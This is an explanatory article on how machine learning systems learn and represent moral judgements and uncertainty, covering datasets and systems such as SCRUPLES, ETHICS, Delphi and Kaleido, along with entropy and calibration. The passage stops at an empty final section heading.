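# How machine learning systems represent moral values and their uncertainty

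## What does it mean for a machine to hold a moral value, or to be unsure about one?

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these systems are trained specifically on moral judgements. Researchers collect thousands of descriptions of situations, each with people's verdicts on it, and train a network to predict the verdicts on new ones. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are instead trained to predict text in general, which contains a lot of praise, blame and advice. Many developers then train their models further on people's ratings of the answers.

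Either kind of system will answer a question about right and wrong with a moral judgement, a verdict on one particular act or situation. A moral value, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm, is more general and counts for or against many acts. Inferring the values a machine holds from its judgements takes some work, and explaining what its uncertainty consists of takes more.

### From a situation to a probability

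A neural network turns words into numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a score for each possible answer. For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) gathered about 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and some 625,000 verdicts from other users. In one anecdote, the writer shuts the door on a salesperson before the pitch begins. The network assigns a probability to each of five verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story gives too little information to judge.

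Suppose the last layer gives a score of 2 to "the other person" and 0 to each other verdict. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the numbers are positive and add up to 1. The verdict blaming the salesperson gets 0.65, and each of the others gets about 0.09. All seven people who voted on the real anecdote blamed the salesperson, so a training step on a case like this would raise the 0.65.

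A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token, often a word or part of a word) and builds its answer one token at a time. It has no separate entry that marks an action as wrong, but *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to work out a moral choice from these probabilities. In one of its 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, your mother is terminally ill, in constant pain, and asks you to help her die. You can refuse or assist. "I refuse", "I would not do it" and "Option A" all mean the same thing, so the probability of refusal is the total probability of every string that amounts to refusing. There are too many such strings to list, so Scherrer and colleagues drew ten answers to each phrasing of the question, sorted them by rule into the two actions, and counted the answers for each action.

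In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. This avoids repeated sampling, but it leaves out any reasoning the model would write before answering, and they note that models that reason first can reach different conclusions.

Under the sampling method, a probability of 0.5 for refusing means that about half of a large number of answers would favor refusing. But Scherrer and colleagues also entered 0.5 when a model gave no usable answer to a phrasing of the question.

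### What people think is wrong, and what is wrong

*Morality* (Barrett, 2026) distinguishes the descriptive use of the word "morality", which refers to what people judge to be good or bad, from the normative use, which refers to what actually is good or bad.

Assisted dying shows the difference between a descriptive claim and a normative one. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in May 2026 Americans were split almost evenly over doctor-assisted suicide; the Miami Herald gave the figures as 49% "morally acceptable" and 45% "morally wrong". This is a descriptive claim that a better poll could correct. "It is wrong for a doctor to help a patient die" is a normative claim, and a poll could settle it only for someone who already believes that morality is whatever people agree on. Some thinkers do believe this, as Barrett notes, while some moral realists think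 a whole community can be mistaken. The first view is hard to apply here because someone has to choose which community counts, and communities disagree. *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid* (Leppert, 2026) reports that 60% of white evangelical Protestants call physician-assisted death morally wrong, against 5% of atheists.

Even a description of public moral opinion depends on how the question is asked. The Pew survey behind Leppert's figures offered a third answer, "not a moral issue", which 29% of respondents chose. Another 35% chose "wrong" and 34% chose "acceptable". A network trained on one of these surveys would learn a different picture of public opinion from a network trained on the other.

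Machine learning makes it easy to confuse descriptive and normative claims. Lourie and colleagues state explicitly that they model descriptive ethics, the norms of a community. But a system trained on their data returns verdicts such as "the author is in the wrong", which are worded as normative claims, and users are not reminded that these verdicts are based on Reddit votes.

### Three senses of representing a value

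Researchers who write about the values "in" a model can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

In the least demanding sense, a machine holds a moral value if it can predict people's moral judgments. Researchers can test this by comparing the share of people it predicts will give each verdict in new situations with the actual share. The test has to include cases that divide people, because *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models match people's judgments on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees but fail to capture the range of verdicts where people disagree strongly. Even a perfect score would show only that the system can predict opinion, just as a good pollster can accurately forecast a vote on assisted dying without having a view on it.

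A stronger claim is that a model gives stable verdicts of its own. Here "its own" means only that the model is asked for a verdict rather than a forecast of other people's verdicts, and "stable" means that the same moral content keeps getting the same answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with four models on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts on 4–13% of the dilemmas when given the identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Across three ways of posing the task, only 35.7% of model-scenario pairs kept the same verdict. Some of this inconsistency may come from the measurement, because one of the three ways allowed free-form advice,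 which another model then sorted into five categories, and two human annotators doing the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time.

A model's verdicts also have to be consistent with one another. If it treats betrayal as worse than disrespect, and disrespect as worse than unfairness, it should treat betrayal as worse than unfairness. Otherwise its choices cannot reflect a single ranking of values. Wasson and colleagues tested five models with comparisons of this kind. In 36 of 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, though often weakly. But swapping which option came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. People show order effects too, so this does not by itself distinguish models from people. Still, a ranking inferred from one run of questions may be of very little use in predicting the choices in the next.

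Strong models pass a stricter test on questions of fact. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three settings, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and gave the model 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they estimated a single hidden number for each case, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and checked whether it predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. A moral version would need one number for "how wrong is it to assist?" that predicts a model's ratings, advice and choices. The flip rates above give some reason to expect a worse result, though the comparison is loose. People also dispute whether there are moral facts for such a number to be a belief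 about.

In the third sense, a machine holds a moral value when its network contains a state that carries moral information and its output depends on that state. Good answers are not enough to show this, because a model might produce them by matching phrases from its training text with no stable organisation underneath, which Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) call "moral mimicry" in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They looked for that organisation using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added in some versions. Rival accounts hold that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. To find a "care" direction, they averaged the network's internal activity on stories about violations of care and subtracted the average for other stories. When they added that direction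 to the activity of the running model, a technique known as steering, its answers that bear on care shifted predictably.

The second step matters more than the first because a researcher may be able to read information out of a network that the network itself never uses. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that the system use the information for the task at hand. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has a similar requirement for beliefs, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity, meaning that the same internal code should work across subjects. Steering is good evidence of use, but not proof. It shows that pushing on a direction changes the output, but not how much the model relies on that direction without that intervention.

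A machine can predict people's moral judgments, make moral judgments of its own, or represent a moral value internally, and none of these guarantees another. A network trained on forum votes may predict well without producing anything we would call its own judgment. A language model may have a clear direction for care in its activations and still reverse its advice when the options are listed in a different order.

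### Four ways to arrive at 0.5

In the earlier example of the mother who asks for help to die, a system might put the probability that assisting is wrong at 0.5. At least four different situations could produce that number.

People may disagree about the act. If half would condemn it and half would not, 0.5 describes the public correctly, and more data will not change it. The polls ask about help from a doctor, not from a son or daughter, so they are only a rough guide to the split in this case. Disagreement in a group is also different from doubt in its members, since an evenly divided public could consist entirely of people who have no doubts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in 54,827 judgments on 135 everyday dilemmas. When opinion was close to evenly split, the more certain side was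 sometimes the larger one and sometimes the smaller.

An output of 0.5 may also reflect missing training data. If the training examples included nothing like this request, 0.5 may be the average of two possibilities, that nearly everybody would condemn the act or that nearly everybody would accept it. A few hundred answers from real people would settle which is true. Lourie and colleagues point out that a softmax output of 0.5 can mean either an even chance that everyone picks a verdict or certainty that half of them do. They had to change the network's last layer to distinguish the two.

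The number may also come from the wording. A model might always answer "refuse" when refusal is the first option and "assist" when refusal is the second. Each answer is firm, but the average over both orders is 0.5. Wording can affect people's answers too. Yi's *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* reports that in 2024, 71% of Americans thought the law should let doctors end a patient's life "by some painless means", while 66% thought it should let them help a patient "commit suicide". Yi attributes the gap to the stigma of the word "suicide", but the two questions also describe different acts, so wording may not account for all of it. It is similarly difficult to reword a moral question for a model without changing its meaning.

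Last, a person can be uncertain about morality itself. Someone may know exactly what the public thinks and still wonder whether the right moral theory forbids all killing or requires weighing the suffering that an earlier death would prevent. Philosophers describe this state with credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A person with a credence of 0.5 in each theory has a credence of 0.5 that assisting is wrong, provided the second theory favours assisting in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes moral uncertainty from uncertainty about facts, such as whether the prognosis is right. More polling would not reduce moral uncertainty, though an argument might. Credences alone don't settle what the person ought to do, because the theories can also differ in how much they take to be at stake.

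It is far from clear whether any language model has credences in moral theories. A model can write fluently about being torn between duty and mercy, but the probabilities it uses to generate that text are probabilities of words rather than of moral theories being true.

### Entropy and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

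H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

in units called bits. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. At 0.9 it falls to about 0.47, and at 0.99 to about 0.08.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so all four versions of the 0.5 above have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Wording instability is the easiest of the four to detect, by comparing two entropies. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the options. The first entropy is that of the probabilities averaged over the six forms, and the second is the average of the entropies calculated for each form. For the model that always picks the first option, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0. For a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 in every form, both are 1 bit.

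In the scenario about the dying mother, four of the leading models of 2023, including GPT-4, gave refusing to help her die a probability of at least 0.75 across the phrasings, which corresponds to an entropy of at most 0.81 bits. The American public is split almost evenly on doctor-assisted suicide, which gives an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. Scherrer and colleagues had asked the models to choose an action rather than forecast public opinion, so the difference is not a prediction error, but it does show that a model can strongly favor one answer to a question that divides people. They suspected that tuning on human preferences had caused this.

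Low entropy means that a system is confident, but whether it should be is a question of calibration, the match between confidence and some standard. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. For a moral verdict, one could compare a model's confidence of 0.8 with the share of people who give that verdict, or with how often such verdicts are right. The first comparison requires a survey, and the second requires an agreed list of right answers, which nobody has for a case like the dying mother.

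## What does a model learn from examples of moral verdicts?

Nearly everyone gives the same verdict on many everyday acts, unlike in the case of the dying mother, and researchers can train a network on these acts. They pay people to label each situation, for example as "wrong" or "not wrong", adjust the network until it predicts the labels well, and then test it on situations they kept out of the training data. This procedure is called supervised learning, and engineers also use it to separate spam from ordinary email.

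The adjustment relies on a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the label that people chose. The penalty is 0.51 if the network gave that label a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. An algorithm calculates how a slight change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the penalty, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many thousands of batches. Using anything that predicts the labels will lower the penalty, whether or not it has much to do with morality.

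### The five parts of ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers checked the labels.

The justice part labels whether an explanation for treating someone differently is reasonable. If a volunteer at a homeless shelter stops giving Jenny extra food, "she found a job and rented an apartment" is a reasonable explanation, but "she told me she was pregnant" is not. The deontology part, named after the theory that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, pairs requests with excuses and roles with obligations. For example, rain is a fair excuse for not painting the house. The virtue part labels whether a character shows a given trait. A man who holds an elevator door with his foot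 is labeled polite but not rude.

The fourth part, on well-being, goes under the name of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Workers ranked similar scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The network learns to give each scenario s a number U(s), and the probability that people prefer the first of two scenarios is

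P = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂))).

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and equal numbers give 0.5. A network can score well by learning what people enjoy. A committed opponent of utilitarianism knows this just as well, so a high score does not make a model utilitarian.

The fifth part, commonsense morality, asks whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. It mixes scenarios of a sentence or two with longer stories from Reddit, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories on which at least 95% of voters agreed. They deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, so the case of the dying mother could not have appeared.

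In three of the parts, a model earned credit only if it labelled every item correctly in a group of four or five near-identical ones. Random guessing gets a group of four right one time in sixteen, and it scores about 24% over all five parts. The best network of 2020 averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder test of items that other networks tended to get wrong. GPT-3, a general language model that saw a few examples but had no special training, averaged 39%.

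Those scores are out of date, but current performance is hard to establish. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, averaged about 0.7 on *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same five-part structure, but much stronger models have come out since. The English items have also been on the web for six years, so a new model's high score might partly reflect training on the test. Researchers still use similar tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

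### How Delphi was built

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a much larger attempt online: Delphi, a web page where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. Within months it had answered more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took their approach from a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect people's judgments on many cases and look for the principles behind them. They started from cases because rules such as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" conflict in practice, and because a programmer who picked the rules would be imposing a personal morality on everyone else.

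Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgments from five existing datasets: Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the short commonsense items of ETHICS, and comparisons from Scruples.

| Dataset | What it contributes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am" | 1,449,134 |
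| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, ranked by acceptability | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios with a clear verdict | 20,948 |

The total number of entries overstates how many separate judgments people made. About 87% of the entries come from Social Chemistry, which contains about 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues used templates to create more entries from these rules. They turned statements into questions, added background details, and reversed rules to create statements that Delphi should reject.

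Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters. An intermediate version called UNICORN had extra training on commonsense questions, such as what happens when someone touches a live wire, but this added 0.3 points at most. Delphi answers in two main formats. Given an act, it returns one of three categories (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral claim such as "women cannot be scientists", it agrees or disagrees and adds a short phrase. A third, minor format compares two acts.

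### How accurate was it?

The headline scores of 92.8% correct for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3 measure different things. Delphi's is how often a majority of three crowdworkers rated its written verdict plausible, averaged over the two main formats. GPT-3's is the average of how often it picked the right category without seeing any examples. When GPT-3 first saw 30 examples and raters judged its written verdicts the same way, it scored 82.8%, so Delphi still leads by a substantial ten points. "Plausible" is a generous standard, since two opposite verdicts on a disputed act can both be plausible. On the stricter task of choosing among the three categories, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi scored 80.4%, while always giving the most common answer would score 40.6%.

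The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds two later models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. The paper concludes that general training alone does not teach a model to fully predict human moral judgment. That seems too strong, because GPT-3 with 30 examples did better than the far more capable GPT-4 with none. A good part of the gap probably comes from a lack of examples showing the Norm Bank's categories and phrasing.

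They also found that one thousandth of the training data, about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9% accuracy, and the full set raised this only to 93.2%. This also suggests that the network had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on ordinary text, and that the labels mainly taught it how to turn that knowledge into verdicts.

Delphi was good at adjusting its verdicts to added details. It labeled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". On 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test this, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 in its better setting.

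### Known failures and attempted repairs

The same sensitivity to detail produced Delphi's worst mistakes. It returned "okay" for performing genocide "if it creates jobs" and for torturing a cat "if others don't see it". It rated practicing drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Jiang and colleagues suggest that phrases that usually accompany good acts can reverse the verdict on a terrible one. If so, the network was partly adding up how pleasant the words were, a shortcut that works for most of the training examples.

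Other errors reflect who supplied the labels. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. To look for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.1% of those about people identified by wealth or class. When the researchers replaced "have" with "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have described how the world is rather than denied that people deserve these rights, and a reader who sees only "no" can't tell which.

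Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. For Delphi+, crowdworkers corrected the system's answers to 78,131 questions from the public site, many of them about race or gender, and further training on these corrections lowered the 1.3% to 0.7%. The journal version adds a hybrid system that doesn't rely on a single verdict. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it generates paraphrases, splits the act into parts, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from hand-written rules such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then marks which verdicts contradict each other and searches for the overall answer that leaves the fewest conflicts, weighted by importance, which in this case is negative. On deliberately provocative questions, they found the hybrid 3.7% more accurate than Delphi, but it was 2% less accurate on the ordinary test.

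The hybrid gives up part of the original plan, because someone now has to choose the rules. Rawls argued similarly in 1971 that principles of justice and people's judgments about particular cases should correct each other.

### Which moral philosophy did Delphi absorb?

Nobody wrote a moral theory into Delphi, but it must have learned some regularities to handle new cases. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for these regularities using questionnaires that psychologists give to people. They could use only the public website, so they saw Delphi's answers but nothing inside the network. They turned each questionnaire item into several prompts and averaged the results to reduce the effect of wording.

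The first questionnaire has 44 items on three kinds of moral concern: autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community, and divinity (including purity and religious rules). Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy and the least to community. On the second, which is based on Moral Foundations Theory, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Delphi agreed with every item on treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but with no item that justified harming someone for the greater good.

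This is roughly the profile of young, educated, liberal Americans. The crowdworkers were mostly young, white and college-educated in the original datasets that report demographics, and other research has found that such workers lean liberal. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mirrors the people who labelled its data.

The match is suggestive, but the test has weaknesses. Delphi agreed with every statement in one half of the foundations questionnaire and rejected almost every direct negation. Fraser and colleagues had to add milder statements, with words such as "sometimes" and "rarely", to find any differences between foundations. They also noticed that Delphi did not handle "sometimes" as people do, so part of the ranking may reflect how it processes adverbs.

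Delphi's responses to short stories were less consistent. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar from killing five people, as the questionnaire would predict, and it rejected eight other sacrifices of this type. But it accepted pulling a switch that would kill one person and save five. It condemned the acts in all five stories about disgusting behaviour that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog, although people who think mainly in terms of autonomy tend to see nothing immoral in them. It also labelled 11 of 16 harmless oddities wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Together, the questionnaires and stories suggest that Delphi generally leans towards its labellers' values but doesn't follow a single moral theory.

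### Can a system give verdicts and only describe?

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model of people's moral judgments. Weeks after its release, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argued that a system of this kind cannot be descriptive, because a moral judgment ranks some acts or states of the world above others, and a machine that produces one is therefore prescribing, whatever its makers intend. The revised and broader version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), calls such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

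Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's opinions is a poor way to reach moral verdicts. Averaging works for guesses about the weight of an ox because someone can weigh the ox. An average of moral opinions has no such check, and where most people are prejudiced against Roma, the average will be too. People also revise their morals through argument and dissent, but when a machine gives a verdict, there is nobody to argue with or hold responsible. They add that conflicting judgments are normal in a description of a population but make no sense as a single set of instructions.

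Another objection is that Delphi judges from a few words, which often leave out who is acting or what led up to the act, and nobody can list in advance which missing facts would matter. People choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality instead of on paper. Short descriptions also make it harder to separate moral questions from other kinds. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

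In the revised Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing their system to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that treating the majority's view as binding would need a further argument, which they do not offer, and they warn users not to take Delphi's answers as advice. They also argue that conflicting judgments in the data are no obstacle in principle, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They accept, however, that Delphi does not reconcile judgments in the way the philosophers have in mind.

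The reply succeeds against the claim that every moral sentence must prescribe. A travel guide that calls it rude to eat with your left hand is describing a custom, which its author may find silly. But the guide identifies whose custom it is, and a survey gives percentages and describes its sample. Delphi returns "it's wrong" with none of this information, and the Norm Bank's crowdworkers were not selected to represent a population. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi's scores to choose the next sentence in computer-written stories, preferring the more moral continuation. That makes the verdicts a standard, even if the training was descriptive. Talat and colleagues are right about that kind of use and about how the answers read to a visitor. They have not shown that a descriptive version is impossible. Such a version might report that "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call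 this rude".

The objection about context mostly still holds after this reply. Delphi's answers change sensibly when a user adds a relevant detail, but the user has to know which details to add. The crowdworkers who labelled a phrase without context must have imagined some typical case, and the label does not record which one. Jiang and colleagues list moving beyond short snippets as a problem for future work.

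### Reasons and spread

When a person's view of a case becomes a label, the reason for it is lost. Two people may both accept killing a bear to save a child, one because a child's life is worth more than a bear's and the other because anyone may defend their family. They would disagree about killing a bear to save a stranger's two dogs, but their labels for the first case are identical, so a network trained only on those labels can't learn which principle to apply to other cases. The genocide example is an extreme case of the same problem. Training rewarded the right verdict on cases where "it creates jobs" was a good sign, but the labels didn't include the fact that job creation could never outweigh mass murder. Other researchers have since collected people's values and reasons along with their verdicts.

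The other loss is the spread of opinion. Suppose ten people label an act and seven call it wrong. If training uses all ten labels, the total penalty is

−7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p),

where p is the network's probability for "wrong". It is smallest at p = 0.7, which matches the group. If the researchers first take a majority vote, only the label "wrong" remains, the penalty is −ln p, and training pushes p towards 1. The opinions and the network are the same in both cases, but the second network will be almost certain about an act that three people in ten accept.

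ETHICS leaves out disputed cases. The drawback, as Hendrycks and colleagues found, is that a trained network's confidence was little better than chance at separating contested Reddit stories from clear ones. Jiang and colleagues kept differing labels from different people for Delphi+, but a user still received a single verdict. Fraser and colleagues recount that an early version of Delphi responded to abortion with "it's murder" and a later one with "it's acceptable". Neither answer showed users that Americans were divided. In a 2021 Pew poll they cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal.

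## Can a model learn the reasons behind a verdict?

Suppose a friend cooks you an awful dinner and asks whether you liked it. Labeling a lie here as "okay" leaves out the reasons for that verdict. A dataset could include them by listing the relevant considerations, such as honesty and the friend's feelings, and noting whether each counts for or against lying and how much it matters. It could also give the argument that leads from these considerations to the verdict.

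### Values, rights and duties as data

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built ValuePrism, a dataset of such considerations. They selected about 31,000 situations from 1.3 million queries that visitors had typed into Delphi. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that a person might consider. Here a value is a good or ideal that people pursue, a right is a claim that someone has against others, and a duty is an obligation that holds whether or not the person wants to meet it. GPT-4 also marked each one as supporting the act, opposing it or depending on context, and explained the connection. The dataset has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation.

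Crowdworkers then checked a tenth of the data. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries and accepted the stated direction for 87%. When asked to add anything missing, workers did so only 0.35% of the time, though thinking of a missing value takes effort and a paid worker can easily skip it. In a separate study, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with the entries for 100 situations, and their answers did not differ significantly between groups. This test is fairly easy to pass, because people who disagree about abortion can still agree that life and autonomy are both relevant to it, but disagree about how much each should count.

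Sorensen and colleagues used the data to train Kaleido, a language model in five sizes. Given a situation, it generates considerations, scores each one's relevance, predicts whether it counts for or against the action and writes an explanation. The full system generates 100 candidates and discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones. Raters preferred lists from the 3-billion-parameter version to GPT-4's lists 55.5% of the time, but they also tended to prefer longer lists, and Kaleido's were slightly longer.

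The relevance score is the weakest part. During training, the relevant examples were considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the irrelevant ones came from other situations. The score therefore estimates how likely GPT-4 is to mention a consideration, not how much it matters. When Sorensen and colleagues compared the scores with the share of people who called each consideration relevant, the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size.

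### Working through the lie

In the paper's example of "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty is a relevant value that opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being is a relevant value that supports it. Economic well-being is irrelevant. The explanation given for honesty is that "it may be better to tell the truth even if it hurts feelings".

Kaleido's main purpose is to list considerations, but the researchers also added a formula that combines them into a verdict on an act a:

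V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a).

For each consideration v, R is its relevance and V(v|a) is its direction. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic, and they leave out the "depends on context" option.

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports the lie | Opposes the lie | Weighted support | Weighted opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.720 | 0.080 |
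| Total | | | | 0.765 | 0.935 |

Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.45 for the lie and 0.55 against it. The entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum. A user who thinks honesty is irrelevant can set its weight to zero, which changes the result to 0.9 in favour and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

High entropy here means that weighty considerations point in opposite directions, and Sorensen and colleagues found that it helps identify hard cases. Entropy tended to be higher on the ambiguous scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote than on their clear ones, although nobody had trained Kaleido to tell them apart. It also tended to be higher for social rules that crowdworkers expected fewer than half of people to accept. But a conflict between values is different from a disagreement between people, since nearly everyone might forgive the lie about dinner while admitting that honesty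 counts against it.

Listing considerations also makes errors easier to find. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido marks law-abiding behaviour as opposing the act, although driving at the speed limit is legal. A user can see this mistake and delete the entry, which was impossible with Delphi because it gave only a verdict such as "it's wrong". Kaleido also avoided one of Delphi's worst faults in a small test, producing nothing in favour of ten terrible acts. But Kaleido predicts people's verdicts less accurately than Delphi. On the short ETHICS scenarios in Delphi's test data, the formula was right 77.9% of the time and Delphi 86.2%, though only Delphi had been trained on such verdicts.

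Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to learned weights in general because deliberation can change how someone understands a situation, and the old weights then no longer apply. Kaleido can adjust if the description changes, so that health becomes relevant to a kiss when one of the people is sick. But, as with Delphi, someone has to think to mention the illness.

### Interviews and the moral graph

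The reasons in ValuePrism came from GPT-4. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected reasons from people instead, using a method called moral graph elicitation. They consider words like "honesty" too vague to guide a model, because two people who value honesty may look for different things when they choose what to say.

In their interviews, a chatbot asks what a person pays attention to when making a choice, and which of these things matter in themselves rather than as a means to something else. It then writes a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. One card about honesty, "Honest Exchange", involves choosing precise words and inviting the other person's view, while another, "Embodied Authenticity", involves noticing whether your words feel true to yourself. At the friend's dinner, someone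 following the first card might tell the truth tactfully, and someone following the second might tell it bluntly. The chatbot asks about personal choices even when a participant starts with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

Participants then compare the cards. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who has switched from one value to another in a certain context, and participants say whether this person has become wiser. Becoming wiser here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, scores each value by the arrows pointing to it and gives more weight to arrows from values that score well. If people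 judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, then C benefits from both judgments, even if nobody compared it with A.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three prompts: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who refuses to do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise.

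These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and people can feel fairly treated by a process that gets the answer wrong. The figures also don't show how a model trained on the graph would behave, since the researchers left that training to later work. Some of the votes may reflect persuasive writing, because the researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge this risk. Giving other participants the same story in reverse would help measure this effect.

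Two other results are open to more than one reading. Participants picked cards written for a different prompt about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were general enough to suit almost any conversation. On the abortion prompt, the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion themselves was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it climbed the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The researchers hope this means that values held by people with relevant experience will rise in the ranking without anyone naming experts in advance, but the evidence so far is one card in one country.

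### Do people have to label the reasons?

Ordinary text is full of moral argument, so a network might learn to tell moral considerations apart without any labels. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) tested this with sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. The study used 35,108 tweets that annotators had labelled with five moral foundations, each divided into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal.

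Park and colleagues trained one network without the labels, using a method called self-supervision. It learned to assign similar numbers to two slightly different encodings of the same tweet, and to keep different tweets apart. A second network used the labels to pull together tweets that shared a moral concern and push apart those that did not. Only the second network formed distinct clusters for the different virtues and vices. They conclude that self-supervision alone is not enough, but Yu and colleagues have since found directions for the same moral foundations inside general language models. The result may therefore reflect this training method more than learning from text in general.

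### Training on arguments

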